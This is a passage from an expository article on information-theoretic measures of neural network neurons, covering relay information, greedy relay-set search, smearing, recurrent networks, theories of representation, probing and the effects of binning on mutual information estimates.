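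Together, the two neurons relay the full 1 bit. This is less than the sum of their separate figures because each figure includes synergistic information, which is available only from the two neurons in combination. You therefore can't treat relay information as a total that the neurons divide between them.

Redundancy has the opposite effect. If we replace the OR neuron with two identical copies, each with half the original weight on its connection to the output neuron, the network produces the same outputs. But each copy has zero relay information, because the other copy and the AND neuron are enough to determine the output. If we score the two copies as a set, they still relay 0.689 bits.

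The network may still need a neuron that scores zero. If you knock out one of the copies, the sum that reaches the output neuron never exceeds 0.5, so the network never outputs 1. The other copy still carries the information, but the output neuron's weights are set for two copies.

The OR neuron and its copy both still score zero if only the original is connected to the output, because knowing the copy's state is enough to know the original's. Hintze and Adami's condition stops a useless copy from scoring above zero, but it also gives the neuron being copied a score of zero.

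One way around this is to choose which other neurons to take as given. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, define the information flow of a neuron T about a variable M, such as the correct label, as

F(T) = max I(M;T|T′)

where T′ can be any set of neurons in the same layer, including none. The maximum picks the set that makes the neuron most informative. For either OR copy, the best choice is the AND neuron alone, so the score stays at 0.689 bits however many copies there are. Here are the scores that the different measures give an OR neuron:

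| Measure | No copy (bits) | With an identical copy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the output | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Intersection information, raw input and output | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Relay information, raw input and output | 0.689 | 0 |
| Information flow about the output | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The first two rows match because the OR neuron and the output both depend entirely on the raw input. Any information they share is therefore about the input, so intersection information adds nothing to the ordinary score unless you use a named property instead of the raw input.

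Information flow is hard to compute for large layers, since each neuron in a layer of 20 has 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, possible sets T′. The formula also doesn't account for the route to the output, so a neuron can have a large flow even if all its outgoing weights are zero, as Venkatesh and colleagues point out. They found that cutting connections with more flow tended to change the output more in small networks, but the relationship was weak in a larger one.

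### Searching for the relay neurons

Relay information scores a set, so you still have to decide which sets to score. A layer of 20 neurons has 2²⁰ − 1 non-empty sets, just over a million. Hintze and Adami avoid trying them all by removing one neuron at a time:

1. Start with every hidden neuron in the relay set.
2. Move each neuron in turn out of the relay set, so that it counts as one of the remaining neurons. Calculate the relay information of the neurons still in the set, then put the neuron back.
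3. Permanently move out the neuron whose removal left the most relay information.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the relay set is empty.

This algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best available step each time without looking ahead. It needs N(N+1)/2 tests for N neurons, or 210 for a layer of 20. On a desktop computer, the greedy search took Hintze and Adami about 30 seconds for all ten digits, whereas trying every set took about 24 hours. They estimate that the greedy search could handle 1,000 neurons in the same 24 hours. Their estimate assumes a single test takes no longer in a larger layer, which seems optimistic.

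The paper's pseudocode for the algorithm differs from its text in two ways, and the text is the version that fits the formula. The pseudocode picks the neuron whose removal leaves the least information, so it would remove the most important neuron first. It also doesn't count the neuron under test as one of the remaining neurons.

The order of removal ranks the neurons from least to most important. Hintze and Adami also score each neuron by adding up all the relay information lost up to and including its removal. They use this running total because removing one neuron from a tightly linked group can destroy all the information at once, which would make the group's other members seem to contribute nothing. But the total depends heavily on the order of removal. In the XOR network, the two hidden neurons tie at the first step, so the algorithm chooses one arbitrarily. The first one removed gets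 0.311 bits and the second gets 1 bit, although neither is more important.

Ties cause larger errors when neurons are redundant. In the XOR network with two OR copies, removing any one of the three hidden neurons leaves 0.689 bits. If the algorithm removes an OR copy first, it can then remove the other without losing more information, and it correctly ends with the AND neuron, which relays 0.689 bits by itself. If it removes the AND neuron first, it ends with a single OR copy, which relays nothing.

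Hintze and Adami discuss a similar failure, in which a group of three neurons carries the same information as another group of two, and the algorithm has no good basis for choosing between them. They suggest following every tied option, but didn't try it because it would take much more computing time and they didn't expect redundant groups to be prominent in many networks.

### Can a smaller set relay more than a larger one?

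Hintze and Adami justify the search by stating that a set of neurons can't have more information than a larger set that contains it. This is true of the mutual information between a set of neurons and the output, since seeing an extra neuron can't make you know less about the output. They prove this case in their appendix. Relay information is different, because removing a neuron from the set also adds it to the neurons you already know.

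The claim can fail. Suppose two hidden neurons copy two independent fair inputs, a and b, the rest of the network computes a XOR b, and the target variable is a alone. The pair of neurons relays 0 bits, because a gives no information about the output if you don't know b. But if the relay set contains only the neuron for a, you already know b, so a determines the output. That neuron therefore relays 1 bit by itself, more than the pair it belongs to.

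This can also happen in networks that weren't specially designed to show it. In the XOR network with OR and AND neurons, each neuron alone relays 0.19 bits about the first input, but the two together relay 0 bits.

The claim does hold if you use the raw input. Adding a neuron to the remaining ones can only increase the information they carry about the output, and that information is subtracted from the relay information. The claim also holds if you use the correct label and the network never makes a mistake, because the label and the output are then the same. A digit network with 96% accuracy comes close to this, so I don't expect the problem to matter much there. It could matter if you score neurons against a property that affects the output only in combination with other properties. Intersection information avoids the problem, since Pica and colleagues prove that it never falls when you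 add neurons.

### Relay neurons in digit networks

To test the method, Hintze and Adami needed a network in which they already knew where the information was. They trained ten small networks, each with two hidden neurons and one output, to recognise one digit apiece. Then they combined these into a control network with 20 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, without further training. Each output receives input only from its own two hidden neurons, so any information that reaches the output for 4 must pass through the pair trained on 4.

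Hintze and Adami compared this control with an ordinary network of the same size, trained on all ten digits at once. The ordinary network reached 96% accuracy and the small networks reached 98%. The researchers binned the activations using k-means clustering, which divides them into two groups of similar values. They had previously split the activations at the median, which forces every neuron's entropy to 1 bit.

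They used the image labels instead of the pixels as the input variable and calculated relay information for one digit at a time. For the digit 4, the input variable was whether the image showed a 4, and the output variable was whether the network answered 4. If one image in ten shows a 4, no set of neurons can relay more than 0.47 bits about whether an image shows a 4.

In the control network, the search picked out the right pair of neurons for each digit, apart from some noise. One neuron also seemed to relay information about the digit 1, but removing it from the full set lost no information. Some overlap is expected because digits resemble each other. Neurons trained to recognise a 1, for instance, may also respond to a 7.

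The ordinary network had no such pairs. Information about each digit was spread over many neurons, and many neurons had information about several digits. Hintze and Adami call this smearing. If you tried to divide the network into one module per digit, the modules would overlap heavily.

They also checked the greedy search by running the exhaustive search on both networks. Fewer than 0.9% of the sets had more relay information than those the greedy search found. They conclude that the greedy search finds the right set in almost all cases. But if the percentage refers to all the million or so sets, thousands of them could still be better, so the result is stronger evidence that the search finds a good set than that it finds the best one. The layer's 20 two-state neurons also have over a million joint states, far more than the 60,000 images, so some of the differences between sets may be noise.

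Hintze and Adami ran a more direct test by knocking out sets of neurons and measuring how much worse the network became at recognising each digit. Knocking out a larger set tends to do more damage, but larger sets also tend to relay more information, so a correlation between relay information and damage could simply reflect set size. They therefore used a regression with relay information and set size as separate predictors. Relay information predicted the damage much better than set size did, explaining more than 75% of the variance in the control network and more than 45% in the ordinary network.

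The second figure matters more in practice because the method is needed for networks whose relay neurons aren't already known. In the ordinary network, relay information is clearly related to how much damage losing neurons causes, but it may leave about half of the variation in damage unexplained. Hintze and Adami think the relationship is weaker in this network because the information is spread over more neurons.

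They also measured each neuron's essentiality, which is how much relay information is lost when that neuron alone is removed from the full set. In the ordinary network, neurons that ranked as relays often had low essentiality, and they took this as a sign that many neurons were redundant. If so, their main example contained the redundant groups they had expected to be uncommon.

However, the formula doesn't quite support that reading. In a network that makes no mistakes, moving one neuron out of the full set reduces the relay information by exactly the amount that neuron shares with the output. An exact copy of an informative neuron would therefore still have high essentiality, as each OR copy does, at 0.311 bits. Low essentiality means the neuron by itself carries little information about the output, which is just as compatible with synergy. The pseudocode version of the test would give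 a redundant neuron an essentiality of zero, so the interpretation depends on which version produced the results.

### Does training cause the spreading?

Hintze and Adami link smearing to backpropagation, the standard training method, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. The comparison with the control can't establish this link, because the control's ten small networks were also trained with a gradient-based method. Information stays within pairs in the control because the wiring allows no other route. Their group's earlier work provides better evidence, since networks evolved by a genetic algorithm showed less smearing than networks trained by backpropagation.

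A later paper by Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023), *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether smearing could be reduced by dropout, a common training method that disables randomly chosen neurons so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. They trained 100 digit networks at each dropout rate, all with 20 hidden neurons, and calculated the relay information of every neuron for every digit. From this they derived a single measure of how smeared each network was.

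Dropout made networks significantly more smeared over a wide range of rates. This makes sense because a network that keeps everything about the digit 4 in two neurons will fail on 4s whenever dropout disables them, so training with dropout favors spreading that information across many neurons.

Sardar and colleagues also tested the networks on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause mistakes. Less smeared networks were harder to fool. But a small amount of dropout, around 5%, also made networks slightly harder to fool, even though dropout generally increased smearing. So smearing can't be the only factor in how easily a network is fooled, and the study doesn't show that reducing it would help. Testing whether it would is difficult because the researchers had no variant of backpropagation that reliably produces less smeared networks.

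### Networks with memory

The networks so far process each image in a single pass. A recurrent neural network (RNN) receives its input in steps, and its hidden neurons also receive their own activations from the previous step. This gives the network a memory, but it makes relay information harder to measure, because the hidden layer contains traces of earlier inputs as well as the current one. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) avoid this problem in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* by measuring only after the network has received all the input it needs. From then on, the network only has to hold the information until it gives its answer, so its hidden state again lies between the input and the output.

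They compared simple RNNs with two more elaborate types, the GRU (gated recurrent unit) and the LSTM (long short-term memory). Both have additional parts that control when a neuron's state changes. Each network had 12 recurrent neurons and three outputs, and learned one of two tasks. In the memory task, it had to remember a yes/no value from each of three sensors. In the block task, it received input about a moving block and later had to output the block's size, direction and brightness.

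The network received one to five steps of zeros between the last useful input and the answer. This delay was either fixed at one of the five lengths or varied randomly, which made six conditions. The researchers trained 20 networks of each type for each task and condition, 720 in all, and kept only those that reached 98% accuracy.

For each of the three values to be remembered, the researchers ran the greedy search and then knocked out sets of neurons. They started with all 12 and moved to progressively smaller sets by leaving out the least important neurons. Knocking out the neurons that relayed one value damaged the network's memory of that value more than its memory of the other two, in all three types of network and both tasks. Memory of the other values usually got worse too, because the same neurons often relayed more than one value. The researchers knocked out sets instead of single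 neurons partly because losing one neuron often did little harm.

Information about each value was again spread over several neurons. Hintze and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how one neuron could store two values. Its activation is −1.0, −0.2, 0.2 or 1.0, where the sign indicates whether a block is bright or dark and the distance from zero indicates whether it is large or small. With only two bins, you would probably separate the negative activations from the positive ones and miss the size.

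The neurons that carry a value can change over time. The researchers gave networks the three values of the memory task at steps 4, 7 and 10, and calculated each neuron's relay information at every step. In the GRU and the LSTM, the information about each value settled into a group of neurons within about three steps and mostly stayed there. In the simple RNN, it kept moving between neurons, although the network still gave the right answer at the end. A statement such as "neuron 3 represents the first sensor" could therefore be true only at some steps.

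How much the information moved between neurons depended on training as well as on the type of network. RNNs trained with random delays kept it in place much as GRUs and LSTMs did, while those trained with a fixed delay moved it around. This is possibly because a network that always answers after three steps needs the information in the right place only at that moment. If it might have to answer at any step, the output neurons have to be able to read the information at every step, which is easier if it doesn't move.

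Hintze and colleagues suggest that this drifting may contribute to the difficulty simple RNNs have with long sequences. They didn't test this by preventing the drift, and the random-delay RNNs show that drift isn't inevitable in this architecture. Because drift can occur, anyone using relay information should calculate it at several steps before labeling a recurrent neuron.

All these networks are tiny by current standards. The widest layer in any of the three relay studies has 30 neurons, and applications to much larger networks are hard to find. Hintze and colleagues expect no major obstacle, except possibly in scaling to extremely large networks. But if larger networks also spread each piece of information over many redundant neurons, the greedy search will run into more ties, and following every tied option would quickly use up the time the search was designed to save.

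## When does information in a neuron count as representation?

The scores described so far measure how much information a neuron has and, in the case of relay information, whether the link between input and output depends on that neuron. Whether the neuron represents anything also depends on what you count as representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word and sorts the uses into three levels. At Level 1, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. Level 2 adds that the information must be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use. At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does.

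Level 1 is common in machine learning. A hidden neuron counts as representing the image if its activation varies from one image to another. This suits researchers who want to compare the mathematical properties of different layers without arguing about what "representation" means. But by this standard, your heart rate represents how excited you are, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Because mutual information is symmetric, causes also represent their effects. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once.

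Rathkopf adds in *What kind of information is brain information?* that correlation is practically everywhere in a densely connected system like the brain, so finding it doesn't help us understand how the system works. The same is true of an artificial network, where all the hidden neurons depend on the same image. Almost any two of them therefore share some information, and each would represent the other at Level 1.

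Marstaller and colleagues wanted a measure of representation that would exclude a digital camera. Every pixel on the camera's chip carries information about the scene, but the camera doesn't learn anything from taking a picture that would change what it does next.

### Information beyond what the sensors show

Their solution is to count only the information that the current sensor readings don't already provide. If E is the environment, S the state of the sensors and M the internal states, then

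R = I(E;M|S)

Suppose a block that is equally likely to be large or small moves out of view, so the sensors read the same either way. An internal node that still records the block's size scores 1 bit. A node that copies the current sensor reading scores 0, because it adds no information beyond that reading.

The falling-block task requires memory. An agent moves along the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid while a block two or four cells wide falls diagonally towards it. The agent has four upward-pointing sensors, with a blind spot two cells wide in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identify the block's size. To succeed, the agent has to compare readings from at least two moments.

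Marstaller and colleagues evolved two types of network for this task, each with four sensor nodes, ten internal nodes and two motor nodes. One was an artificial neural network whose wiring could evolve along with its weights. The other was a "Markov brain", whose nodes are either on or off and influence each other through logic gates. The researchers ran the evolution 200 times for each type and tested every network on all 80 combinations of 20 starting positions, two block sizes and two directions of fall.

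On average, R and performance both rose over the generations, and both ended higher in the Markov brains. In 18 of the 200 runs, a Markov brain evolved that made no mistakes, while the best neural network got 77 of the 80 cases right. But across the 200 final networks of each type, R correlated with performance only in the Markov brains, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The correlation for the neural networks was −0.10, not significantly different from zero.

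They nevertheless conclude that R increases with performance in each type of network. This is true of the averages, but any two quantities that both rise over 10,000 generations will be correlated, even if neither depends on the other. So for the neural networks, the experiment doesn't show that a higher R makes a network better at the task. The researchers suggest that these networks found it harder to form memories because each neuron can only apply one fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

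The evidence that R measures memory is better. As the Markov brains evolved, their movements at first depended more on the latest sensor reading, then less. In both types of network, the internal states also had more information about the world two steps earlier than about the world at that moment.

A network that classifies an image in a single pass has no such memory, and R is then zero for every neuron. Let E be the digit, S the pixels and M a hidden neuron. The pixels fix the neuron's activation, so no uncertainty about it remains, and

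I(E;M|S) = H(M|S) − H(M|E,S) = 0 − 0 = 0

A neuron that turns on for every 4 and nothing else scores 0, and so does a neuron that never turns on. Adding random noise to the network doesn't change this, because the noise has nothing to do with the digit. R therefore measures memory rather than feature detection, so it is no use for finding out what the neurons in an image classifier recognise.

The score depends on what you count as the sensors. In Marstaller and colleagues' networks, a signal takes one time step to travel from node to node, so an internal node always lags behind the sensors and could score above zero even in a network without loops. The activations in a language model depend on all the text so far. They score zero if you count the whole text as the sensors, but can score above zero if you count only the latest word.

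R also allows some parts of a camera to represent things. If you photograph a parked car and then put the lens cap on, the chip registers only darkness, but the memory card still has information about the car, so by the formula the card represents the car. Marstaller and colleagues say that what a system represents depends on its goals, so they would presumably object that a camera has none, but R contains no term for goals.

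### The property a state shares most information with

Even if a neuron represents something, you still have to decide which of many correlated properties it represents. In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) proposes that a state represents whichever item in the environment it shares the most mutual information with. He calls this theory maxMI and argues that parts of cognitive neuroscience, such as research on face recognition, already follow it implicitly. Rathkopf describes a similar practice in perception research, where neuroscientists assume that the stimulus that best fits a cell's function is the one that shares the most mutual information with the cell's response.

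The theory gives a sensible answer for the neuron that detects closed loops in digits. The neuron shares 0.12 bits with "the digit is even" and 0.97 bits with "the digit has a loop", so by the theory it represents loops.

However, adding detail to a description can never reduce the information it shares with a neuron. A neuron that turns on only for a 4 shares 0.47 bits with "the digit is a 4", with "which digit it is", and with the exact pattern of pixels. In a deterministic network, no description can share more information with a neuron than the pixels do, because they share the neuron's entire entropy. Taken literally, the theory would allow every neuron to represent the raw input.

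Heemskerk prevents this by restricting the candidates to those that could help explain something the system can do, such as recognising faces. He takes his idea of function from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who defines a part's function as what it contributes to an ability of the whole system, whatever the part's evolutionary history. For a network that recognises digits, the candidates might be the ten properties "is a 0" to "is a 9".

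This restriction also determines whether a neuron can make mistakes. Imagine that a neuron turns on for every 4 and also for one 9 in ten, namely those that look most like a 4. If all digits are equally common, it shares this much information with three possible properties:

| Property | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Is a 4 | 0.42 |
| Is a 9 | 0.00 |
| Is a 4, or a 9 that looks like one | 0.50 |

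Suppose the candidates for what a neuron represents are 4s, 9s, and "4 or 9". If you allow all three, "4 or 9" ranks highest, and by that standard the neuron is never wrong. If you allow only single digits, the neuron represents 4s, and it makes a mistake when it turns on for a 9. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Mutual information can rank the candidates, but it can't determine which ones to include.

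For an artificial network, the training objective is an obvious place to look for a function. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that this makes functions easier to identify than they are in animals. The function is less clear for a language model that developers first train to predict text and then adjust for another purpose, since the two stages have different objectives.

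### Why the input always has at least as much information

The maximal-information theory compares several properties for one neuron. If you instead compare several states for one property, the data processing inequality causes trouble. The digit influences a neuron only by way of the image, so

I(digit; image) ≥ I(digit; neuron)

If the amount of information about the digit determines what represents it, no neuron or whole layer can do better than the raw pixels. All the network's processing would then be useless at best. The same objection applies to brains, because the signals leaving the retina already contain information about which object you are looking at, and later stages can't add to it.

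The usual reply is that information only counts if something can extract it. Harding points to the idea of "usable information", also known as V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. You first choose a set V of allowed decoders. Each decoder takes the state T and gives a probability for every possible value of the property Y. Usable information is the difference that T makes to the best decoder in the set:

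I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

Here H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any allowed decoder achieves when given T, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without T. If you allow every possible decoder, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T) is the ordinary mutual information.

In the XOR network, restricting the decoders changes the comparison. Suppose you allow only linear decoders, which compute a weighted sum and convert it into a probability. The best linear decoder that reads the two inputs gives each answer a probability of 50%. One that reads the hidden layer can subtract the AND neuron's activation from the OR neuron's and get as close to certainty as you like.

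| | Two inputs | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Usable by a linear decoder | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The hidden layer adds no information about the answer to what the inputs already carry, but it makes all of that information usable. This is what processing can achieve, and it makes the hidden layer a better candidate than the inputs for representing the answer.

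Scoring neurons one at a time already restricts the decoder in a similar way, since it can use only one number. Neither XOR input alone has any information about the answer, and a single pixel usually has very little about the digit. The objection is therefore a bigger problem when you compare a neuron with the whole image than with one pixel.

A single neuron can still contain information that a linear decoder can't extract. For example, a hypothetical neuron's activation could be −1.0, −0.2, 0.2 or 1.0, where the sign represents a block's brightness and the distance from zero represents its size. If all four values are equally common, the neuron contains 1 bit of information about size. Large blocks are at both ends of the range, but a linear decoder can only give one size a steadily higher or lower probability as the activation increases, so it extracts none of this information. The next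 layer would need at least two neurons to separate large blocks from small ones.

### Choosing the decoder

In practice, researchers usually train a decoder on the activations and see how well it predicts the property. They call such a decoder a probe. Harding explains how its results relate to mutual information. A probe's average error in bits, known as the cross-entropy loss, can't be lower than the uncertainty that actually remains about the property. If Z is the property and h the activations, then

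I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

With ten equally common digits and a probe loss of 0.5 bits, the activations must carry at least 3.32 − 0.5 = 2.82 bits of information about the digit. The real amount could be higher. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of probing, notes that researchers often take a poor result to mean that the property is absent. But the probe may be too weak to find it.

A probe can also be too powerful. If it is complex enough to recognise digits from raw pixels, its success with a hidden layer is little evidence of what the network has done. Harding describes a common check, which is to give the probe a similar task with randomly assigned labels. A probe can only do well on this task by memorising the examples, so one that does well provides only weak evidence about the network.

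Whether a decoder is fair depends on who or what is supposed to use the information. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only to someone with the key. Rathkopf gives the example of a secret message hidden in the file of a puppy picture. A modem might receive 2 megabits, while the person waiting for the message receives one bit, meaning either "attack" or "wait".

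In a neural network, the obvious user of the information is whatever comes after the neurons you are testing. Linear decoders are popular because an artificial neuron starts by computing a weighted sum. Baker and colleagues point out that these decoders may be too restrictive for brains, because a single biological neuron can compute more than a weighted sum, or not restrictive enough, because most cells receive signals from only a few of the others. Harding suggests choosing decoders that resemble the rest of the network and are no more complex than necessary, but leaves open exactly how to do this.

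Information can also be easy to extract without being relevant to the task. Baker and colleagues cite an image classifier trained only to name objects. A linear decoder could extract each object's position from the classifier's middle layers, but not from its input or output layers. Whether this counts as representation at Level 2 depends on whether the information must be useful for the task as well as easy to extract.

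### Does the network have to use the information?

A neuron can carry relevant, easily extracted information and still have no effect on anything. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with people who watch a field of moving dots and judge its overall direction. Some parts of the nervous system carry information about single dots, others about clusters or the whole field. At Level 3, only the states that contribute to the judgment represent the direction.

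The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes representations as internal states whose relations to the world a system can exploit to perform some task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, turns a similar idea into four conditions. An internal state of a system represents a feature if:

- the state carries information about the feature, meaning that their mutual information is above zero;
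- the system can exploit that information;
- doing so enables behaviour related to the feature that still works when conditions change slightly;
- the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

Yetman claims that anything meeting all four conditions is a representation, but not that every representation has to meet them. A map of Toronto shows what the conditions require beyond carrying information. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. You can navigate by the map, and your route then depends on what it shows, so it represents the streets. It doesn't represent the ink supply, because you don't use it for anything related to ink. Using the map to soak up spilled milk doesn't make it a representation, because that use doesn't depend on what is printed on it.

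The third condition is there because a network could, in principle, produce the right answers from a memorised list. Its internal states might then share a lot of information with the input without standing for any general feature of it. Yetman cites an experiment with Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being told the rules. At its best, it chose a legal move 99.99% of the time. When the researchers retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible sequences of play, it still scored 99.98% on a test that included the missing sequences, which a memorised list would not have contained.

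This result makes a list implausible, but it doesn't show which internal states represent the board. To show that, you need to know what happens when a particular state changes. Harding says a network uses its information about a property if removing only that information makes the output worse.

Removing one piece of information while leaving everything else unchanged is difficult because the same activations can have information about several properties. Harding's example is a language model that fills in the missing verb in "The man with the children [blank] at us". It has to choose "waves" over "wave", so you might suspect that it uses information about which nouns are singular. But if removing that information also accidentally scrambles the model's information about the structure of the sentence, and the model then chooses the wrong verb, you can't tell which of the two it needed.

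Knocking out a neuron has the same weakness, since it removes all the information the neuron carries. If a neuron has information about both loops and the amount of ink, damage to the output shows that the neuron matters, but not which property it matters for.

Harding's definition covers one task at a time, and Yetman objects that a representation should help to explain many tasks. A map of Toronto explains how you get between any two points in the city, not just how you took one route. Baker and colleagues raise another problem with requiring that information be used. Somebody who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone can't yet use its meaning, but the phrase may become useful once they learn the language. Level 3 excludes the phrase until then, while Level 2 can include it.

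Baker and colleagues therefore don't treat the higher levels as more correct. At a 2024 neuroscience conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they used when thinking about representation and which they used when publishing. Some said they used a lower level when publishing, but nobody said the reverse. The poll was informal and had few participants, but the result fits the fact that correlations are usually easier to establish than causes.

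### Can a neuron be wrong?

Harding adds the condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent, because researchers use representations to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. For example, if the language model BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, one possible explanation is that it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

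*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state can carry the information that something is true only if it really is true. If representing something meant only carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Mutual information allows for errors, so the neuron that turns on for every 4 and for some 9s still shares information with "is a 4".

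But mutual information doesn't identify the mistakes, because it is an average over all inputs. Harding points out that it makes no sense to ask how much mutual information a single activation has with a property. That activation is a constant, which has no mutual information with anything. It carries information only because the neuron could have had other values.

Mutual information ignores how states are labeled, so it also can't show that a system has mixed them up. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching their eyes. At first this person reaches for objects on the wrong side, although their visual system has just as much information as before about where the objects are.

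You could try to avoid the averaging by looking at a single term of the sum. When the neuron turns on for a 9, the term for the property "is a 4" is the logarithm of how often the neuron is on when the digit is not a 4, divided by how often it is on overall:

log₂ (0.0111 / 0.11) = −3.31 bits

The negative value means that seeing the activation makes it seem less likely that the image is not a 4, even though it isn't one. You can call the activation an error only after settling which property you think the neuron represents, because the sign depends on that property. If the property is "is a 4, or a 9 that looks like one", the same activation on the same image gives log₂ (1 / 0.11), or +3.18 bits.

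Harding looks at how the rest of the network uses the activation. A state misrepresents a property if correcting what the state encodes about that property, while leaving everything else unchanged, improves the output. In the BERT example, you would change the state so that decoders identify "waltzes" as a noun, and check whether the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

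This definition can miss errors that cancel out. If two states are both wrong but together lead to the right answer, correcting only one makes the output worse, so neither counts as a misrepresentation.

Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of the four conditions because a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain success or failure. Someone holding an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a map that shows only the highways correctly will still serve a driver who never leaves them. These examples are good evidence that a representation can be accurate without leading to success, or inaccurate without leading to failure. They are weaker evidence against requiring that a representation be capable of error, because the highway example depends on the rest of the map being wrong.

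The difference matters when you try to explain a network's mistakes. Suppose the digit network answers "4" when it sees a 9. If the neuron for 4s turned on and raised the activation of the output for 4, it had the right effect for a 4, and Baker and colleagues would call this a misrepresentation. If the neuron stayed off, as it should for a 9, and a badly adjusted weight further on produced the wrong answer, they call the failure misuse. To tell the two apart, you need to know how the neuron's activation affects later layers.

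## How far can the estimates be trusted?

A neuron's mutual information score is an estimate that depends on how you bin the activations and how many inputs you use. Poor choices can give every neuron in a network the same score, or make a neuron seem to have information it lacks.

### What happens without bins

Suppose you run 10,000 images through a digit network and record one neuron's activation at the computer's full precision. The activation depends on hundreds of pixels, so it may well be different for every image. If so, the activation identifies the image, and the mutual information between the activation and the image's identity is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The same is true of any other neuron whose activations are all different, even in an untrained network.

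The mutual information between a neuron's activation and the digit fails in the same way. Each activation value occurs with only one image, and that image shows only one digit, so every neuron seems to identify the digit perfectly and scores 3.32 bits.

The 13.3 bits depend only on the number of images, and with 20,000 you would get 14.3. If the input can vary continuously, the mutual information has no upper limit. For an activation spread evenly between 0 and 1, each decimal place adds 3.32 bits. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* that the true mutual information between a continuous input and a continuous activation is generally infinite unless the network itself adds noise. To get a finite value, you have to calculate as if the network sorted its activations into bins or added noise to them, even though it does neither.

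### Choosing the bins

Binning gives different images the same value, so the score then depends on which images share a bin. A binned activation can't have more information about the digit than the exact activation, by the data processing inequality, and how much it keeps depends on the bins.

Take a neuron that receives eight equally common inputs, with weighted sums of ±0.25, ±0.75, ±1.25 and ±1.75. It applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and is almost flat towards both ends. You sort the activations into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, then multiply all the neuron's incoming weights by some factor and score it again:

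| Weights multiplied by | Binned information about the input (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 1.00 |

In every row, the eight exact activations differ from one another, so the true mutual information is always 3 bits. The activations cluster in the two bins around zero when the weights are small, and in the two end bins when the weights are large.

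Saxe and colleagues worked out a similar case, with 30 bins and normally distributed inputs. As the weight grew, a tanh neuron's score rose and then fell towards 1 bit, while a ReLU neuron's score kept rising. When they spaced the bins evenly along the weighted sum instead of the activation, the tanh neuron's score no longer fell.

Bins of fixed width also make the score depend on the scale of a neuron's activations. If you halve a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and double its outgoing weights, the network's outputs stay the same. But the neuron's activations are half as large, so they occupy fewer bins.

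Sharing one set of bins among many neurons is riskier still. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so Saxe and colleagues divided the range they observed across all neurons and all of training into 100 equal bins. If one neuron reached 100, another that always stayed below 1 would have all its activations in the lowest bin and would score zero. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that sharing bins across all of training also mixes unrelated factors into the estimate, because the network is different at every stage.

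When scoring single neurons, it is safer to choose the bins separately for each one. Splitting each neuron's activations at their median doesn't depend on scale, because rescaling the activations leaves their order unchanged. However, a median split puts half the images in each bin, which can describe the neuron poorly. For example, suppose a neuron outputs about 1 for every image of a 4 and about −1 for everything else, with small random variations. The upper bin then contains all the 4s, plus other images that make up 40% of the dataset and are there only because of the random variations. The split reduces the neuron's information about whether the digit is a 4 from 0.47 bits to 0.11.

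K-means clustering with two groups puts the boundary halfway between the groups' averages, so it separates the 4s from the rest and gives the full 0.47 bits. Hintze and Adami switched to k-means because they thought it inappropriate to assume maximum entropy for most neurons. But k-means will divide even a smooth spread of activations with no natural groups, and a few extreme values can shift the boundary towards them. A median split is difficult to apply to a ReLU neuron that outputs zero for more than half the images, because the median is then zero and there is no sensible way to divide identical values between two bins.

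No single binning rule suits every neuron, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with different bins and see whether the conclusions change. Panniello, Gillon and colleagues did this with mouse neurons in *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* (2024). They measured activity from the brightness of a fluorescent protein and sorted it into two bins with equal numbers of measurements. The results held with four bins, and also when they estimated the cells' spikes from the brightness and recorded only whether a cell had fired.

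### The dispute over whole layers

The best-known argument about binning concerns whole layers. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained tanh networks to answer a yes/no question about 12 binary inputs, with all 4,096 input patterns equally likely. They sorted each neuron's activation into 30 equal bins, treated the combination of bins across a layer as that layer's state, and repeated the experiment with 50 random sets of starting weights.

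Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases of training. The layers gained information about the correct label for the first few hundred passes through the data, then slowly lost information about the input for the rest of the roughly 10,000 passes. They called the second phase compression and attributed it to the randomness of the training method, which updates the weights using small random samples of the data. They believed compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit but do well on new data as well as on their training examples.

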